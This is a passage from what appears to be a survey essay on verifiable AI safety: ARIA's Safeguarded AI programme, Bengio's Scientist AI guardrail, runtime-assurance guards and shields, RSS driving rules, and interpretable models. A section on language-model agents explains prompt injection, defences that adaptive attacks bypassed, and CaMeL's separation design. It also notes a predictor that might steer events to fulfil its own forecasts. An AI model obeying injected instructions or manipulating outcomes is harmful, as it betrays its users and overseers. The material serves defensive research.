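ARIA planned to award £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work in its *Safeguarded AI* programme. According to the programme's funding page, a first phase paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading general-purpose models had all exceeded expectations, and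 that many of the capabilities the £18 million was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the teams.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and transport, although existing projects continued. The programme had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA judged that events had proved this wrong. Dalrymple then became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

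The second programme thesis followed in May 2026. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that the £18 million went to tooling. The tools are meant to let many AI agents build models and proofs in parallel, in a shared database that can reject any theorem that lacks a valid proof. Where nobody could write a certificate like V by hand, a neural network could learn one and a small trusted program could check it. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because even a perfect proof would not catch a mistake in them.

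Another reason for the change, according to Ammann, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA would work on making society more resilient. ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, and a funding call open until 1 July 2026 invited teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The new focus follows from ARIA's revised view of the risk, because a gatekeeper restrains only AI systems whose operators choose to use it, while verified software can also protect a power grid against an attacker's AI.

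The pivot is therefore poor evidence that certified controllers cannot compete, since ARIA cancelled the work meant to test this, and none of its stated reasons is a technical failure of certificates. The programme also has not demonstrated the original claim that such controllers could outperform uncertified ones. The political half of the plan did weaken, and by 2026 the programme's managers no longer relied on agreement to put gatekeepers around the most powerful AI.

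The results ARIA has described so far are mostly foundational work. It selected 22 theory projects, including one on supermartingale certificates. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and began working with industrial partners. Ammann still aims for convincing demonstrations on important systems before the programme ends in late 2027.

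### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's design uses a trained predictor where the other proposals use a proof. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of initial beliefs and a fixed body of data. Before the system releases an answer or allows an action, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much this would raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If the increase is too large, the guardrail blocks the answer or action.

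The predictor must be honest for this to work, and the data and training are meant to make it so. If a web page claims that a medicine is dangerous, the training data would record which source made the claim and when. The predictor then has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The aim is for it to learn to explain what people write without taking on their goals. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers must not even choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release, since that could favour a predictor that steers events to make its forecasts come true.

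The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. But the theorem assumes a limit on C, so the safety case depends mostly on whether these arguments describe real training. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it has proposed experiments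 to test the assumptions.

The result also has the same gap as the plant certificate. It measures safety against the posterior rather than the world, so an honest predictor could approve a harmful action if its data contained no evidence of the danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and they exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. LawZero maintains that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the safety theorem does not establish that the predictor would be competitive. Bengio and colleagues make that depend on separate premises about how well it would learn.

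By late 2026 Scientist AI was still mainly a design with a partial mathematical argument behind it. Bengio and colleagues list what converting the training data must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but it does not test the new predictor. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and in September LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

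## The view that a simple verified guard should surround the learned part

Dependability engineers work on systems whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. One proposal from their field is to leave the learned part of an AI system opaque and to trust something small enough to verify. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that traditional assurance requires engineers to understand almost completely how the critical parts of a system work. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would surround the learned parts with guards, at least some of which are conventional software that engineers can verify.

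Like Dalrymple and colleagues, they consider a clean test record weak evidence on its own. Airliners may suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a test of that length would take about 115,000 years. Examining the design reduces the testing required. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of roughly 10n more failure-free hours, compared with about n if they know nothing else about the system. Engineers can reach that confidence about a small guard, but not about a large neural network.

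Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of designs. At one end, the safety case relies on the guards alone and assumes nothing about how well the learned components behave. At the other, it relies on the learned components because of how developers trained and tested them. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to stay near the first end but accept that many systems need some of both.

### Two controllers and a switch

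In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this incident to introduce mechanisms that override an unverified controller when safety requires it. The unverified controller was a person in this case, but it could equally be a neural network.

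Many of these mechanisms follow the Simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller that performs well, a simple backup controller and a switch. At each step, the advanced controller proposes an action. The switch predicts the resulting state and checks whether it is in a safe set. If it is, the system carries out the action. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The safe set must exclude some states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if, from that state, the backup controller can keep the system in recoverable states forever.

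Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall and the backup controller brakes at 1 m/s². At speed v, the cart needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the safe set contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. The cart is 2.2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so it needs 2 metres to stop and has 0.2 to spare. The advanced controller proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second. This would leave the cart 1.995 metres from the wall at 2.1 m/s, but it would need 2.205 metres to stop. The switch rejects the action and the backup controller brakes instead. After that tenth of a second, the cart is 2.005 metres from the wall at 1.9 m/s and needs 1.805 metres to stop, so it still has 0.2 to spare.

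Braking always preserves the spare distance, and the switch allows other actions only if they leave the cart in the safe set. A cart that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without proving anything again. Guards appeal to developers of competitive systems mainly because the learned part can be as large and complicated as they like.

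How much the guard reduces performance depends on how often the backup takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule is limited by how well designers can describe the region from which the backup can recover. If their description leaves out many recoverable states, the switch will reject many harmless actions.

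Unnecessary interventions can also make a system less safe. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its developers therefore ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed, so it does not protect pilots at those times.

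### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A shield checks each action, as the Simplex switch does, and can do so during or after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

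If the agent opens the valve, up to 6 litres could enter the tank before the agent is allowed to close the valve again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps at least 4 litres in the tank, because 3 could drain away while the valve has to stay closed.

A program works out such rules by treating the problem as a game. One player chooses the valve position and the other chooses any water flow within the stated limits. The program finds every state from which the first player can avoid ever breaking the rules, whatever the second player does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. The game for the tank has 602 states and leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because nobody knows this in advance and the agent can learn it.

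Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation, and that it forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause one. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice. Replacement works even with a policy that has already been trained, but the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), shields also have an advantage when the rules change, because methods that build the rules into training then have to start again.

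Like the crosswind proof, this proof holds only if its model is right. If water could flow in at 3 litres a second, a tank at 93 litres could overflow before the valve closed.

Developers can put a similar restriction inside a language model. Chiatti and colleagues describe output layers that give zero probability to any text that would break a constraint, such as the grammar of a programming language. The resulting program will have valid syntax, but it may still do the wrong thing.

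### The safe distance behind another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that the company Mobileye developed for self-driving cars. No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident.

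Their rule for following another car assumes the worst within stated limits. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The car behind keeps accelerating until its response time is over, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The car behind brakes at b or more, and the car in front at B or less.

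Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The car behind can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The car in front brakes at 8 m/s². At full acceleration, the car behind covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 441/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The car in front stops in 400/16, or 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres. If the car behind can brake at 6 m/s², it stops in 36.75 metres after the response time, and the safe distance falls to 22 metres.

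When the gap becomes shorter than d, the car behind must respond within time ρ and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. Before any collision, the gap must first stop being safe. At that moment it is still long enough for the car behind to respond and stop in time, so no collision can happen before the danger has passed. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

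Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule for cars in the same lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. While the gap is safe, their model lets the controller choose any acceleration within the limits, so the proof covers every controller that follows the rule. They also derived monitors that check whether the controller and the cars' motion still match the model as a car drives.

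Each constant in the formula is an assumption about the road and the other driver. If a wet surface cuts the following car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², a gap of 22 metres is about 18 metres too short. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the first example rises from 40.4 to 45.4 metres. Assuming that the car in front might stop instantly would raise it to 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally if every car kept such gaps. They want regulators to set the constants, which would mean deciding how much risk to accept in return for how much traffic, a choice the proof cannot settle.

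### Guards that rely on learned perception

The formula also needs the speed and distance of the car in front, which a self-driving car usually estimates with trained networks. Suppose the car in front is doing 18 m/s but the network reports 20. The safe distance is 45.1 metres, but the guard accepts 40.4. If the network misses the car, the guard has no distance to check. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise RSS as a safety layer because it checks the main system's actions against that system's own perception of the road.

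In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its classification of her changed several times between vehicle, unspecified object and bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path. A correct rule about safe distances would have been of little use without a stable estimate of where she was heading.

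Some guards avoid the problem because they can measure what they need without machine learning. For example, a guard can keep a drone inside a permitted area by using a conventional navigation system to find its position and a conventional guidance system to turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest designing the task to make such guards possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track instead of sending it into traffic.

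Engineers can build an emergency brake for ordinary roads from radar and conventional software, but it is a crude guard. Drivers behind may not expect sudden braking, and braking does not address every danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A guard with learned perception could act earlier and more gently, but nobody knows how to assure it to the same standard.

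Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate perception for a target of one death in a billion hours. The argument depends heavily on the subsystems making unrelated mistakes. If two systems each miss one object in 10,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one object in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that no feasible test can confirm that the mistakes are unrelated. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and both systems may fail on them.

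Bloomfield and Rushby still think redundancy is useful as one layer among several. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a fully assured shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of disruptive and expensive shutdowns, but the safety case does not depend on it. A car could similarly have a learned safety system that changes lanes early and a verified emergency brake for the remaining cases. This would make a crude guard more tolerable to passengers, but it would not help with dangers that neither system can handle.

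Guards also have to work on real hardware. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced, but the limits of the physical equipment caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

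### Guards for language-model agents

A language-model agent can read emails and web pages and use tools for tasks such as sending messages or changing files. Each tool call is an exact piece of text, so a guard can check it with ordinary software and doesn't have to estimate distances. The difficulty is telling whether the call serves the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text.

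*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this with an older problem in computer security. Attackers used to hide instructions in a program's data. To prevent this, operating systems began marking areas of memory so that the machine could not run their contents as code. Language models have no equivalent boundary, because instructions and data arrive in the same stream of words.

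Many defences try to make the model itself more resistant to attack, for example by marking which text is untrusted. These reduce the risk, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve recent ones. Another defence, Task Shield, checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on a standard test of Task Shield, about 2 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent's utility score was about 70 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. A low failure rate therefore protects less against an attacker than against accidents.

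CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the protection outside the model. It uses two language models and a conventional program called an interpreter. Suppose a user asks the system to email an accountant the total from the latest invoice. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a plan to fetch the invoice, extract the total and email it. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the total, but cannot call any tools. The interpreter runs the plan and checks each step against rules about how each piece of data may be used.

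Text in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, even if it completely misleads the quarantined model. As with Simplex, nobody has to understand either model, because the protection comes from the separation and the interpreter. But if the invoice contains a false total, the accountant will still receive it.

The separation also restricts what users can ask for. Someone may want an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, but the privileged model cannot plan that task without knowing the email's contents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a more flexible policy would require finding the instructions in the data and deciding which ones the agent should follow. If a language model makes that decision, the guard again depends on a learned component, just as a car's guard depends on learned perception. The paper treats how to define and achieve the separation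 of instructions from data as an open research problem.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, tries to state more exactly what protection such designs give. It describes agents in which a trusted monitor allows or denies every tool call, including every attempt to read untrusted content. It compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted content. This isolates the harm that prompt injection adds and excludes harm that the reference agent would also cause, such as harm from a bad plan.

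### Harms outside the rules

A guard can prevent only the harms that its designers have described in a form it can check. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A stationary taxi can block a fire engine without breaking any rule about following distance. Designers can add a rule once they know about the problem, but they cannot expect to foresee every such case.

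This is harder still for general-purpose AI. Bloomfield and Rushby note that when a system has a specific function, engineers can predict its hazards from that function and its setting, but a general-purpose language model could have almost any use. Narrowing the use helps. For example, a medical advice service can block requests about chemical weapons, which its users have no need to make. But no simple program can check whether the medical advice is good, and a person may act on bad advice without the system making a tool call that a guard could stop.

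A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. An aircraft can level its wings and climb, and a computer agent can often decline to act. But if a system advises doctors in an emergency, blocking a doubtful answer may itself do harm.

For these reasons, a proof about a guard can be complete while much of the risk remains in the learned part. Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, but that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

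## The view that learned models should be built so that people can read them

A guard limits what a learned component can do but leaves the component opaque. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would replace the opaque component with one that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that if a model will influence decisions such as those about parole or medical treatment, developers should restrict its form before they train it, for instance to a short list of rules.

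The usual alternative is to train an opaque model and then build a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. The two models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. ProPublica approximated the score with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

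Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of heat maps showing which parts of a picture of a dog an image classifier used. The map for "Siberian husky" was nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The effect of either rule depends on how often readable models perform as well as black boxes.

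### Many models that fit about equally well

Rudin's reason for expecting them to keep up begins with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

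R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error that people will tolerate. If the best model gets 33 per cent of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 34 per cent wrong.

The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, 1 per cent of them are accurate, and the simple models are a random sample of the class. Semenova and colleagues calculate that 526 simple models are enough to guarantee, with 99 per cent probability, that the best of them comes close to the best in the whole class. If only 0.1 per cent of the class is accurate, the number rises to 5,156.

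In practice, simple models are not a random sample of the class, and they could all lie in a part of it where no model is accurate. Semenova and colleagues therefore also prove a result that does not need random sampling, but requires that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it and that small changes to a model have only small effects on its error. These conditions are hard to check for most real data, so the researchers suggest an easier test, which is to run several standard algorithms first. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is probably worthwhile.

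Noise in the data helps simple models compete with complex ones. Two people of the same age with the same criminal record may differ in whether the police arrest them again, so no model can predict arrests almost perfectly. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise pushes developers towards simpler classes of models, because complex models then do worse on new cases, and these simpler classes contain a larger fraction of accurate models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that neural networks dominate image recognition and language, where there is little noise of this kind. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. The argument from noise therefore gives no reason to expect a short rule list to compete in those areas.

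### A short rule list and the COMPAS score

Even if an accurate readable model exists, somebody has to find it. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule must reduce error by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards whole groups of lists once it can prove that none of them would beat the best one found so far. When the search finishes, CORELS has proved that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data.

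*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports a test on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict whether each person would face a new criminal charge within two years. A typical result was this list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
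3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Lists like this from CORELS were right 66.5 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time. Each test set had about 690 people, so chance alone would typically move the accuracy by about 1.8 points. Eight standard learning algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, also showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from CORELS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

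The comparison with random forests tests Rudin's argument better than the comparison with COMPAS does. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if it were published. But nothing predicted these outcomes well. Someone who predicted no new charge for anybody would have been right 54 per cent of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports accuracy on COMPAS data of 64 per cent for members of the public, 65 per cent for COMPAS and 68 per cent for a simple statistical formula.

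A readable model can still be unfair. Both the rule lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges for Black defendants more often than for white defendants. But a reader can see how this happens with the rule list. It uses only age, sex and prior offences, and Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6. People can then argue about whether a court should count those facts.

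### Stronger opaque models for tables

Court records of this kind are tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. For years the strongest models for such data were usually boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees. Tabular foundation models now compete with them. These are neural networks trained on large collections of artificial tables, and they can make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of one family of these models, notes that they are more opaque than traditional methods.

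On average they are also somewhat more accurate. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 data sets and the boosted-tree program XGBoost averaged 0.828. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by risk of default better than CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 data sets.

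In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on four of eight medical data sets and lost on the other four. Its largest gain, 0.016 on heart disease, is well within the variation between runs. It lost by 0.027 and 0.033 on two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU.

All these figures compare opaque models with one another, since nobody can read hundreds of trees at once. They still affect Rudin's case, because a readable model that only matches boosted trees will now often be a few points behind the best available model. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. Loan defaults are noisy, and the results on them count against extending that claim to credit. An advantage of 2 to 4 points means 200 to 400 more correct predictions per 10,000, which a bank might reasonably want.

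Rudin replies that comparing models on a fixed dataset misses part of the benefit of readable models. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. But engineers could read the models, so they found mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm.

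### Models that predict through named concepts

People can read a rule about prior offences because they already know what that variable means, whereas a single pixel means little to them. Rudin describes image classifiers with an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from. Users can see which parts matched, but not how the lower layers computed the similarity.

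Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, use named concepts instead of sample pictures. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives their general form:

input x → concepts c = φ(x) → prediction y = ψ(c)

Suppose the input is an X-ray of a knee. The network φ estimates whether the picture shows a bone spur and whether the joint has narrowed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple formula ψ then calculates disease severity as 2 × spur + 1 × narrowing. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the final prediction. If φ outputs 0.1 for the spur and 0.9 for the narrowing, the severity is 1.1. A doctor who can see a spur in the picture can change the 0.1 to 1, and the severity rises to 2.9.

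This works as intended only if a concept carries the information in its name and nothing else. Researchers call any additional information leakage. Suppose cartilage damage also affects severity but is not on the list of concepts. When there is a spur, the network could learn to report 0.90 if the cartilage is intact and 0.98 if it is damaged. When there is no spur, it could report 0.02 and 0.10 respectively. Rounding these scores always gives the right answer about the spur. But if ψ is flexible enough to treat the four values differently, it also receives information about the cartilage. A doctor who corrects the spur score to 1 then unknowingly deletes that information.

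Developers can block this particular channel by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to ψ. The model then loses accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something needed for the prediction. Developers can instead add a channel for information the named concepts don't cover, which preserves accuracy but lets part of the prediction bypass the concepts that people can read.

### Transparency during training

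In 2020, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued for applying the same general idea to far more capable systems. He wanted developers to be able to inspect an AI before deployment and determine whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. They would need to understand its mechanism to do this. Filan hoped that training could push networks towards transparency with little or no loss of performance, partly because deep networks often do well under constraints and partly because many different models perform almost equally well.

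A commenter replied that the number of good models proves little by itself, just as the large number of players in the National Basketball Association does not mean one can find a short one. The commenter also pointed to a method that trains networks so that small decision trees can represent them. In recognising certain speech sounds, the tree scored about 0.75 and an ordinary network about 0.95, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The commenter expected a fully understood system to cost about 100 times as much as a black box, even if research on dividing networks into understandable parts went perfectly. Filan agreed that the problem was hard but thought too few people had tried to solve it.

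### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a later attempt by OpenAI, measured the trade-off for language models. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. In an ordinary transformer almost every weight has some effect, so each neuron has thousands of connections. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

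For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the circuit, the small part of the network that does the task. In one task, the model has to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. A search procedure learns which neurons or channels it can turn off. Turning one off fixes it at its average value, so it no longer responds to the input. The procedure looks for the smallest circuit that still does the task to a set standard, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

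Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The small circuits were sufficient and necessary for these tasks, at least by this test. A stricter test would replace the supposedly irrelevant parts with varied values instead of averages, and Gao and colleagues say their circuits would not fully pass it.

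The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another's activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last position, where the model predicts the matching mark.

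Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to decide whether a list in the code sits inside another list. Two open brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure from the mechanism is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

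But Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would be difficult to find without already knowing the task. More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This makes the method less dependent on tasks chosen in advance, although explaining individual weights still doesn't explain what the whole model does.

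Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. A sparse model still needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything else, including a sparse model's scattered weights. Gao and colleagues expect some efficiency gains but think models of this kind will probably never match frontier models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

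### A language model with a layer of concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, reports a much lower cost for a less complete kind of readability. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output. To train it, the company built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, with over 33,000 concepts. The model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

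score = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + remainder

A user can therefore see how much each concept raised or lowered the score, and turn a concept down without retraining the model. Guide Labs used this method in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) to steer the model away from giving instructions for explosives.

Guide Labs tested how the concept layer affects performance by training models with and without it, across a more than 1,000-fold range of computing power. The layer made performance slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. The finished model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This second comparison does not isolate the layer's effect, since the models also differed in their data and training. The matched runs are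 better evidence, but the models in them were smaller than the most capable models.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable even if the concepts did not drive its decisions. The exact sum is a partial answer, because each concept does change the score by the stated amount, but it does not rule out leakage. A concept labelled "finance" might also carry information about whether the user seems easy to deceive, and the sum would still be exact. Much of the model also has no label from training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of concepts that the model formed by itself and the company could identify only afterwards, such as one for British spelling.

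The larger limitation is that the concept layer comes after an ordinary transformer. The sum shows which concepts favoured a word, but not how the layers below computed those concepts. Filan wanted to know the mechanism, and by that standard the weight-sparse models come closer, though with a penalty at least as large as the commenter estimated. Steerling-8B supports the hope that some transparency requires little sacrifice, but it mainly makes the last step of the calculation readable. Neither project shows how to tell whether a model might try to do serious harm. Gao and colleagues suggest working towards that goal with fewer resources by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and using it to study only a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception.

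## The view that structure can be recovered from a trained network

Weight-sparse transformers are readable because their developers restricted training, but the restriction requires a great deal of extra computing power. Developers could avoid this extra computation if they trained a network however they liked and recovered its structure afterwards.

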